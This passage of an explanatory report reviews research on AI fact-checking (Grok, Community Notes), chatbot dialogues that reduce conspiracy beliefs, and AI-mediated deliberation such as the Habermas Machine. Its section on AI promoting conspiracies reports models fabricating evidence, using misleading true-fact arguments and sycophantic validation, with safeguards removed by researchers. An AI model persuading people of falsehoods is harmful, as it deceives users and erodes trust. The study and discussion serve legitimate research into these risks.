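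People who don't want to wait for a note can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and usually get an answer within seconds. Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that the newer version of *@Grok Is This True?*, a study of such requests by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, counts 1,555,275 requests in English to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. On 188 posts, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% agreement among the fact-checkers themselves.

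Grok may have been right more than 58% of the time, because the fact-checkers it was compared with also make mistakes. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each fact-checker is right about 77% of the time and no two of them ever make the same mistake. Two fact-checkers would then agree on about 59% of posts (0.77 × 0.77 = 0.59). To agree with them on 58%, Grok would have to be right about 75% of the time. It would then be about as accurate as one fact-checker, but still wrong on a quarter of these posts. With only 188 posts, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. An earlier version of the study, based on 100 posts, found a wider gap (54.5% against 64.0%).

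Grok covers far more posts than Community Notes does. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026, and found that only 3.3% carried a visible Community Note. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51% of the posts to be true. Grok can reassure someone who doubts a true report of a flood, for instance, but Community Notes can't, because X does not display notes confirming that a post is accurate.

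But Grok's answers lack the checks that make notes credible. Nobody rates the answers before they appear, and only 30% of them named a source or gave a link, whereas every note must cite a source. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025 and found that Grok's replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who had asked. Both its errors and its corrections therefore affect fewer people than those in notes.

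Breaking news is particularly hard for AI to fact-check. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory verdicts, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Journalists found the same weakness in chatbots' answers about changing news stories. Yet people turn to Grok more at such moments. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ counted 1.8 million mentions of Grok on 28 February 2026, the first day of a new war with Iran, compared with a daily average of 1.27 million.

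Fake images and video are even harder to check. The British charity Full Fact reports that in tests it began in February 2026, chatbots described AI-generated political banners as real and wrongly placed footage in Iran or Israel. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok missed some manipulated material during the 2026 war but got other cases right by citing human fact-checkers. A newly generated picture of a new event is harder to check than old footage with a false caption, because there is no original for a search to find. Li and Bakker, whose AI writer had little or no advantage over volunteers on posts about AI-generated content, suggest giving such writers reverse image search and SynthID, Google's tool for detecting a hidden watermark. The watermark is good evidence that an image is synthetic, but its absence proves little, because many image generators don't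 add one.

### Whether readers get better at telling true from false

Even an accurate fact-checker helps only if it makes people's beliefs more accurate. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed people true and false political headlines, with or without a fact-check by ChatGPT. ChatGPT recognised most of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones or make them share more accurate news.

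ChatGPT's wrong and uncertain verdicts were part of the reason. DeVerna and colleagues found that people believed true headlines less when ChatGPT had wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain. This can cancel out the benefit of fact-checks. Suppose people without fact-checks believe 60% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, and fact-checks lower both figures by ten points. People then fall for fewer false headlines, but they are no better at telling true from false, because the gap between the share of true and false headlines they believe is still 20 points.

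The result may not hold for current systems. In PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, DeVerna notes that the experiment used a now-outdated version of ChatGPT and showed people a single response. Participants could not question that response, whereas people can in conversations designed to correct false beliefs. In an experiment by Renault, Mosleh and Rand with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. However, participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

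It is not yet known whether Community Notes also make people doubt true posts. The surveys by Wojcik and colleagues used only posts that contributors had flagged as potentially misleading, so they can show only that notes make people doubt posts of that kind. Notes might also make false posts without notes more believable. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which warning labels on some false headlines made unlabelled headlines seem more accurate. Most false claims about the midterms on X had no note, so readers who take a missing note as a sign of accuracy will often be wrong. An experiment could measure both effects by showing people a realistic mix of true and false posts, with AI notes on only some of the false ones, and asking which posts they believe.

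## Conversations with AI that correct false beliefs

A Community Note gives every reader the same correction, whatever their reasons for believing the post. In a conversation, a chatbot can ask for those reasons and respond to them. This should matter most for conspiracy theories, because people who believe the same theory often rely on different evidence. One person who thinks NASA faked the moon landings may wonder why the flag stood out where there is no wind. Another may think the Apollo computers were too weak for the job. Explaining that the flag had a rod along its top edge addresses only the first person's doubt.

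### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans recruited online to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence. Participants then rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept only those who rated it 50 or higher.

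These believers each spent about eight minutes in a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. For a randomly chosen 60%, the model received the person's theory, reasons and rating, and was told to argue against the theory. The control group talked to it about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. Everyone then rated the same sentence again. The control group matters because people selected for high ratings tend to give slightly lower ones the second time, even if nobody has argued with them.

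In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more, a fall of about a fifth in both cases. The change had not faded measurably after ten days or two months. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the difference in the first experiment would still have been 12.7 points.

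That is a large effect for an eight-minute conversation, but most people still believed their theory afterward. In the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. People who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview changed by only about 6 points, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 11.

A professional fact-checker examined all 128 claims the AI made in a sample of conversations about the main theories, and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. The AI did not significantly lower belief in these, but they made up only 1.2% of cases, too few to show whether it can tell real conspiracies from false ones. The confidence interval for the change in belief runs from a fall of 39 points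 to a rise of 52.

All these figures come from the original paper, which needed a correction. *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, by Phelan, summarises a warning that the journal *Science* published in 2026. Costello and his co-authors had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and a coding error had added spliced rows to the public data. The corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, appeared in September 2026. It has 748 people in the first experiment instead of 774, and the average effect is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). These experiments are reassuring because Costello, Pennycook and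 Rand took part in most of the other follow-ups.

### Why the conversations work

People might change their minds because the AI gives them good evidence, because it is patient and friendly, or because they think a machine has no agenda. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants.

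| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly worse than the original. Without evidence, the AI told stories and appealed to people's feelings, such as by asking them to think of the victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks. These appeals probably lowered belief by even less than 3.8 points, since in a second experiment with 903 people, belief fell by 1.4 points among those who had only chatted about something unrelated.

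The groups in the first experiment were too small to reveal differences of less than about six points, so friendliness or apparent neutrality may still help a little. The instruction not to use evidence also removed facts, sources and logical arguments together, so the experiment can't show which of them matters most. Still, evidence seems to be the main reason people changed their minds. People who distrusted AI also changed their minds, though somewhat less than others. According to *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, the effect does not depend on people knowing they are talking to a machine.

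Costello and his co-authors infer that people could be about as persuasive as the AI if they had comparable evidence. Few people have that evidence, since they would need to know a lot about the moon landings, vaccines and the Kennedy assassination to answer whichever theory came up.

The evidence also seems to need to be tailored to the person. In the second experiment, a single message written for the individual lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation. A general fact sheet did much worse in a study of newer theories. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,514 people who held conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments took place within 11 days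 of each event. Talking to an AI about the theory lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did, while the fact sheet lowered it by only about one point. The fact sheet contained 15 pieces of information with citations, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*.

Seven points is about half the effect on older theories, which is not surprising given how little investigators knew. Almost nothing was public about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on facts and more often pointed out, rightly, that it was too early to draw conclusions. Ordinary chatbots were less careful after Kirk's death. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025) reports that they gave contradictory or inaccurate answers to people who turned to them for news.

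Costello and colleagues also checked whether the conversations made people more sceptical of the next conspiracy theory. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a second gunman hid on Trump's property. Among people who had earlier discussed their theory with the AI, the odds of thinking that the truth about the second gunman would stay hidden were about half as high as among the others. But after the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church, and only a small one on general conspiracy beliefs.

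The method also works for some very old prejudices. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report that brief conversations reduced belief in such theories. Outside experiments, the main obstacle is getting believers to take part. The participants in the 2024 experiments were paid, and a committed believer has little reason to open a chatbot meant to prove him wrong.

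### Four weeks of judging news with an AI

Someone can learn from a chatbot that a rod held up the flag on the moon without becoming better prepared for the next false claim. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who discuss news with an AI get better at judging it alone. Of the 105 people they recruited, 67 completed all three sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4, and passed the attention checks.

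At the start of each session, participants judged four news items by themselves, each a headline with a picture. Two of the four were AI-generated fakes. Participants then discussed each item for up to nine rounds with a chatbot that ran GPT-4o and could search Google. The chatbot tried to change their minds about items they had judged wrongly and supported their correct judgments. Participants then judged the four items again, and finally judged new items without the AI.

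| Comparison | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| With AI, compared with the same items before AI | +21.3 |
| Alone, straight after using AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 |
| Alone, at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 |

Rani and colleagues conclude that AI helps people detect misinformation immediately but may weaken their ability to detect it in the long run. Their study can't establish the long-term harm, because everyone in it used the AI. People who had spent the same four weeks judging news without AI might have got worse too, perhaps from boredom. The fakes in the last session may also have been harder, since Rani and colleagues spread 49 items over the sessions. Over the four weeks, accuracy fell by 15 points overall and by about 26 points on fakes, but hardly changed on real news. Participants had apparently not just become more trusting,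 since that should have raised their accuracy on real news.

A lasting loss of skill is better measured at the start of a session, when people have not just spent about half an hour relying on a chatbot. The 6.8-point fall in accuracy at that stage could easily be due to chance, with a confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Accuracy at the start of the session was also slightly higher in week 2 than in week 0. Rani and colleagues suggest that the steeper decline after using the AI partly reflects tiredness or short-term dependence, from which people recover between sessions.

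The data don't clearly show that people did worse after using the AI than before it. Participants judged only four new items at each stage, so a single mistake changed a person's score by 25 points. The two declines differ by 8.5 points, but a rough calculation from the published statistics gives this difference a margin of error of about 12 points.

The evidence that people did not improve is stronger. By the start of the last session, each participant had discussed eight news items with the AI. If these conversations had taught them to recognise fakes, their accuracy should have gone up, but the top of the confidence interval is a rise of less than two points. A larger improvement could have gone undetected only if the items in the last session were harder.

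The 21-point gain with the AI is also too favourable, because participants discussed only items that the AI had judged correctly. Rani and colleagues first tried the system on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong. Participants who started out wrong switched to the right answer in 81% of conversations. That rate and the 21-point gain imply that participants were right about 73% of the time before talking to the AI. If they had followed the AI just as readily on the six removed items, the gain would have been about 13 points by the reliance formula. The study could not measure whether they would have done so.

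### Questions that teach and answers that persuade

Rani and colleagues also had a language model label the style of each conversation, and compared the styles with people's accuracy on fakes at the start of sessions. Accuracy was higher where the AI had asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.46) or had people reflect on their progress (0.34). It was lower where the AI had compared the story with known facts (−0.40), cross-checked it against other sources (−0.35) or given the answer immediately (−0.31). But while people were using the AI, guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy, though this could be due to chance.

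The chatbot may have asked more questions because people were already good at judging news, so this result doesn't show that questions teach that skill or that ready-made answers fail to. The chatbot was supposed to persuade people who had judged an item wrongly, so it had more reason to present facts to people who were bad at spotting fakes and more room to ask questions of people who were already right. Rani and colleagues also examined 21 styles, so about one would probably pass the usual test of significance by chance.

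The randomised trial in Turkish schools is better evidence that hints help people learn. Evidence changes people's minds about a particular claim, but if hints also help people learn to judge news, a chatbot that presents all the evidence may leave them with nothing to practise. It could perhaps ask what looks suspicious about a picture before giving its own evidence.

To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that presents evidence, one that asks questions first, or no AI, and give everyone the same mix of items in every session. The group without AI would show how much accuracy declines from boredom alone. A longer test at the start of each session, with perhaps 20 items instead of four, would make it much easier to tell a real loss of skill from random variation.

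### The same method in the service of conspiracies

If what looks like evidence changes people's minds, false evidence might too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false and 2% as true.

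| AI | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference. One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o made up evidence for this, the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

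Participants did not notice when the AI was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against, and no more biased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading kind. This may be partly because the misleading AI took their suspicions seriously, much as a sycophantic chatbot would, while the other AI told them they were wrong.

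All participants began near the middle of the scale, where beliefs can move in either direction, so the results don't show that a chatbot could convert people who firmly reject a theory. Debunking also had some advantages over arguing for a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues had participants write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After the AI argued for the theory, that proportion rose by at most about 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they tell others than about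 what they believe, because spreading nonsense can damage their reputation.

Corrections worked well too. After the first experiment, Costello and colleagues told the misled participants what the AI had done, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant who worried about chemicals from planes ended at 10% belief. Outside an experiment, though, nobody tells people a few minutes later that a chatbot has misled them.

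### Persuasion and accuracy

When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but remained about as good at debunking them. This suggests that requiring AI to be accurate does little to reduce its persuasiveness when it argues for something true.

Part of the reason is that GPT-4o sometimes failed to follow its instructions. In 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really argue for it, and often ended up arguing against it once it began listing accurate facts. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect of the standard version, although only about 6% of its claims in that condition were clearly false. Checking claims one at a time would not catch a chatbot that truthfully says the CIA once drugged people without their knowledge, and leaves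 someone to conclude that the government is doing it again from planes.

Making more false claims did not clearly make the models more persuasive either. When promoting theories, Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 41% of the time, yet Claude changed beliefs at least as much. Catching false statements is therefore only a partial defence against a misleading AI.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the exception among the newer models. It followed the instruction to promote a theory in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. This shows that developers can build a capable model that mostly refuses to mislead people in this way. But all the models in these experiments are now old, and even if one version refuses, later versions may not. Someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can also choose a different model,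 or remove a model's safeguards as the researchers did.

AI seems to persuade people about politics in much the same way. *Just the Facts* cites two studies from 2025. Lin and colleagues found that AI canvassers in the Canadian and Polish elections were much less persuasive when they could not make factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues compared ways of persuading people on British political issues, and telling the AI to use a lot of facts and evidence worked best. A campaign could presumably use this method even if some of its evidence was false, and it might not have to hide its purpose. When Costello and his co-authors warned people that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, the conversations were not measurably less effective.

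*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* considers AI that is extremely persuasive but not reliably truthful. People normally take a convincing argument as a reason to believe its conclusion. But if an AI can argue equally convincingly for true and false conclusions, its arguments are no better evidence than a sycophantic chatbot's agreement. The paper warns that this could undermine beliefs formed through argument in general, because people would often be unable to rule out that a persuasive AI was behind the argument.

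This would be a strange lesson to draw from the successful debunking experiments, where the AI's claims were nearly all true and people ended up with more accurate beliefs. People can check some of the facts in an argument, such as the rod in the flag, but this doesn't reveal the facts it leaves out. To find those, it helps to ask another chatbot for the best case against the conclusion, preferably in a new conversation and with a chatbot from a different company. The corrections in Costello's experiments suggest that people will listen to such a case even right after being thoroughly misled, although those people had also learned that the first AI had deceived them.

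Most users can't see a chatbot's instructions, so they can't tell whether someone has told it to mislead them. Outside testers can check whether it would comply. They could tell each new model to promote a range of false theories, as Costello and colleagues did, and publish how often it does so. They should count both false claims and misleading arguments built from true facts, because counting only the false claims would miss much of what changed people's minds.

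## The Habermas Machine and AI-mediated deliberation

In the debunking experiments, researchers decided in advance which side the AI should argue for. They can't do that for a question such as whether 16-year-olds should vote, because the answer depends on people's values as well as on facts. Yet people who disagree about it have to live under the same rule. Democracies sometimes handle such questions through *deliberation*, in which people exchange reasons before they decide. In a citizens' assembly, for instance, randomly chosen members of the public discuss a controversial policy. Assemblies are slow and expensive, and each one includes only a few people.

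Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator to find a statement that a whole group can endorse, and tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who made free and reasoned discussion central to his theory of democracy.

### How the machine writes a group statement

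Participants work in groups of about five and never talk to one another. Each person privately writes a short opinion, and a language model turns the opinions into 16 possible group statements. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank these drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner. The machine repeats this to produce several winning drafts, which the participants rank themselves. Each person then writes a criticism of the group's top-ranked draft. The machine uses the criticisms to produce revised statements in the same way, and the group ranks those too. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

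Suppose Maya, Joe and Lin discuss the voting age, and the second model predicts these rankings of three drafts:

| Draft | Maya | Joe | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lower the voting age to 16 for all elections | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B: try it in local elections first | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| C: keep the voting age at 18 | 3rd | 1st | 3rd |

Each draft is one person's first choice, so counting first choices would produce a tie. The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. Joe and Lin prefer B to A, and Maya and Lin prefer B to C, so B wins. (If no draft beats all the others, the method compares chains of pairwise wins and rates each chain by its weakest win.) The method also keeps near-copies of a draft from splitting its vote. This helps because language models often write several versions of the same idea.

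The result depends on correct predictions. If the model wrongly predicted that Joe preferred A to B, A would beat both other drafts, even though A is his last choice. Participants can correct such a mistake only if they see a better draft.

Joe might now object that many 16-year-olds would vote as their parents do. A revised statement could keep the local trial but add that schools should teach politics first, and that some members still doubt whether 16-year-olds would vote independently. The group could repeat this cycle, but the experiments stopped after one round of criticism.

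### The comparison with human mediators

The experiments took place in the United Kingdom in 2023. Apparently, 2,473 of the study's 5,734 participants gave answers that helped train the models, and only 439 took part in the comparison with human mediators. In each of 75 groups, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator and received some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The others saw one of the mediator's statements and one of the machine's, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

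That is a modest lead over amateurs, and a professional mediator might have done better. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), and participants tended to favour longer statements, but they still endorsed the machine's more strongly after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the opinions.

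The developers consider the machine's speed more important than its lead in quality, since it takes seconds and a person takes several minutes. This seems right, because a mediator that is only as good as an amateur is still useful to the many groups that have no mediator.

The human mediators' statements did not go through a round of criticism. In other experiments, participants preferred the machine's revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. This might have been only because they had put effort into criticising the original. To check this, Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people rank revised statements, some of which the machine had written without seeing the criticisms. They ranked the statements that used their criticisms above those that didn't, so the criticisms themselves evidently helped.

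### Whether groups came to agree

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a four-to-one split scores 60 and a three-to-two split scores 20. The score rose by about eight points on average after people used the machine. In a group of five, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals about one such switch in every five groups. In one set of experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

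Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions, without seeing a group statement. But the AI may not have been essential, because groups seemed to converge similarly when they had preferred the human mediator's statement. The important part may be collecting opinions privately and proposing a compromise.

A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, representative of the UK population, also used the machine. They discussed nine questions online in three weekly one-hour sessions. Opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the questions, though the evidence is weaker for three of those five.

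| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Four of these five shifts were towards positions usually associated with the left, so a political slant in the language model is an obvious possible explanation. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no reliable link (P = 0.15). This is evidence against a slant but doesn't rule one out. All five shifts were also towards agreeing with the wording participants saw, so people may simply agree more readily the second time they answer. The assembly had no control group to test this.

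A group can also agree on something false. The machine does not check facts, and the assembly left out the expert testimony that real assemblies normally include. The experiments therefore show that AI can help people find a shared position, but not that this position is better informed than the opinions it came from. They also didn't test whether people still held their new views weeks later, or whether a group that talked face to face would have done better. No real decision depended on the results, so participants had little reason to bargain or exaggerate their views.

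### What happens to minority opinions

A mediator could raise its approval by writing what the majority thinks. Tessler and colleagues checked for this by using software to place each opinion and each group statement on a line between the two sides of the question. They calculated how much weight the statements gave to the minority, which made up 29% of a group on average. The weight was 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Criticism from the minority evidently moved the revised statements towards its side.

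Participants themselves still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. Among groups that disagreed at the start, the majority grew in about 30% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The majority may have had better arguments, so this shift is not necessarily unfair, but it could also be conformity.

The measure covers a statement's overall position, not its reasons. A compromise on the voting age could be close to Joe's position but leave out his worry about parents' influence. Someone who later read only the statement would not learn about that worry.

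Ordinary language models do worse with larger numbers of opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten policy questions, and had language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated, among other things, how well summaries represented those opinions. The researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to grade 18 language models. They found that the summaries systematically underrepresented minority views.

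The small model's scores matched people's own ratings imperfectly, with a correlation of only about 0.48, although the best general-purpose language model reached about 0.20. The finding is still plausible, because earlier research cited in the study found the same problem. It also doesn't contradict the Habermas Machine's results, because the machine had safeguards that a model summarising hundreds of comments in one go lacks. The machine handled five opinions at a time, chose among many drafts by predicting everyone's preferences, and gave people a chance to object.

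A summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support can still lose important information. If ten of 300 residents raise an objection, it gets ten words in a 300-word summary. That may be enough for a preference about the colour of a new library, but it is too little if those ten residents are the only ones who know that the site floods every winter. A summary meant to inform a decision should therefore list rare factual claims separately, so that somebody can check them.

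### Where the developers would use it

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) relates the machine to a "trilemma" described by the political scientist James Fishkin. Ideally, everyone in a democracy would take part, count equally and think the issue through, but it is hard to achieve all three at once. Elections include everyone equally but require no discussion, while citizens' assemblies involve careful discussion among equals but leave almost everyone out. The developers hope that AI can make discussion practical for far more people.

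The developers want the machine's statements to be proposals that people can amend or reject, not binding decisions. A human mediator could also use it just to produce a first draft. The developers suggest using it in online discussions, large consultations and, more speculatively, negotiations over the text of a law or treaty. They think some of the most practical uses may be local, in school boards, universities and neighbourhood associations. These seem the best places to start, because the groups are small and members can easily tell whether a statement misrepresents them.

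The Habermas Machine is harder to use with large groups. With a thousand opinions, nobody can easily check whether the machine has invented one, and a statement that everybody accepts may be too bland to be useful. The developers propose working in stages. A thousand residents would split into 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements ten at a time, and finally combine the ten results. People could inspect the statements at every stage.

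This makes the treatment of minorities even more important. Suppose 30% of residents oppose a plan and everyone is seated at random. Opponents would be in the majority at only about five of the 100 tables. If each table passed on only its majority view, the opposition would almost vanish after one stage, and the final statement could look unanimous. The method works only if each table's statement also records who disagreed and why.

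The developers also acknowledge that the predicted rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and that participants may learn to misstate their views to sway the result. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings. In the example, Joe could then have pointed out that A was his last choice.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some philosophers and political theorists object to the goal of consensus. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces and how it affects people's autonomy. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, who did not want deliberation to aim at consensus.

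Palomo Hernández makes this argument in detail in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*. He reads Habermas as asking people to be open to agreement, which means trying to convince one another instead of imposing their will. They may well end up disagreeing, and Habermas has called consensus "unattainable". A discussion may therefore succeed by showing two sides exactly where their values conflict, whereas the Habermas Machine has to produce a statement that people endorse.

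The developers reply that common ground need not mean full agreement. A statement can record where the group agrees and where it disagrees, and people can accept it as a fair account of their dispute. This is a good answer in principle, but the machine selects statements for predicted approval, and people may prefer a warm statement about shared values to one that describes their conflict. Researchers could test whether the machine leaves out disagreements by listing the conflicts in each group's opinions and counting how many appear in the final statement. Zaghouani proposes requiring every statement to name unresolved conflicts in a dedicated line, and letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them.

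Palomo Hernández also argues that the choice of goal is political, although the designers present it as neutral, and that the same is true of the choice of topics. DeepMind's researchers wrote 175 sample questions, had a language model produce thousands more, and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. The sample questions covered horoscopes and corporate taxes, but he suggests that they could have included the regulation of big technology companies. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) extends the criticism to the wider enthusiasm for technical solutions to democratic problems.

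The criticism of the topics applies mainly to the experiments, since a town could use the machine on questions its residents had chosen, as Palomo Hernández partly concedes. It is harder to leave the goal open, because every mediator has one, including a human who decides when a discussion has gone on long enough. Anyone can read the machine's voting rule, which is an advantage, and its operators could replace it with one that gives more weight to minorities. But somebody has to choose the rule, and a company that sells AI shouldn't choose it for a public body. Participants could vote on it before they start.

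The most serious criticism may be that participants never answer one another. They write and vote alone, so nobody has to defend a claim to the person it would affect. The developers point out that privacy lets people be candid without worrying about what others will think. They accept that it may also prevent people from building trust and empathy, which matter more when the same people have to carry out the decision together. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post about the machine, recommends that AI support these human relationships. A trial could randomly assign groups to the machine, a conversation with a human mediator, or both in turn, and compare how well they cooperate a few months later.

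### Polis and the option of leaving disagreement visible

On Polis, an online platform that predates the Habermas Machine, participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. Instead of writing a common statement, the software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support across them. Community Notes similarly selects notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful.

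In the voting-age example, Polis might show Maya and Lin on one side and Joe on the other, with all three in favour of teaching more politics at school. They would have to work out for themselves whether this could form part of a compromise. Polis's results are easier to check than an AI's prose because they come directly from votes, and they show where people disagree. But a vote on a one-sentence statement doesn't show a person's reasons, and people can only vote for a compromise if someone has submitted it.

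The two methods could work well together. An organiser could use Polis to find out where a town disagrees, then have small groups use the Habermas Machine to look for compromises on the most divisive points. If an AI summarises the results, the organiser should publish the votes alongside the summary so residents can see whether it leaves out a view that many of them hold.

### People who would rather not take part

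AI can widen participation only if people are willing to join. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people representative of the adult population in Germany. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in a public discussion, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. In three of the descriptions, chosen at random, an AI did the task, and in the other three a human did. People were less interested in taking part when an AI did the task, and they expected a lower-quality discussion. The difference was larger among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who saw it as beneficial.

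Sharoff (2026) notes in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* that the survey did not show people any AI output. Participants in the British experiments knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements and often liked them, so experience may reduce the reluctance. But those participants had already agreed to take part, and people who decline won't have the experience that might change their minds.

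Jungherr and Rauchfleisch worry about a new divide between people who are comfortable with AI and people who aren't. How much this would distort the results depends on the topic. Suppose half the public distrusts AI and is half as likely to join as the other half, so they make up a third of the participants. If 60% of them oppose a new road and 40% of everyone else does, opposition among participants will be 47% instead of the true 50%. But if the topic is AI regulation, and 90% of the distrustful want strict rules compared with 30% of the others, support among participants will be 50% instead of 60%. Organisers could correct for this by recruiting set numbers of people with each attitude to AI, or by offering a version run by humans. But where there is no money for human mediators, there may be no deliberation at all without AI.

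### Agents that deliberate on people's behalf

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and vote. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that removes most of this work. An AI agent interviews its user and stores what it learns. It then joins discussions by itself, writes opinions in the user's name, proposes statements and ranks those of other agents. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement from the agents' rankings. By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

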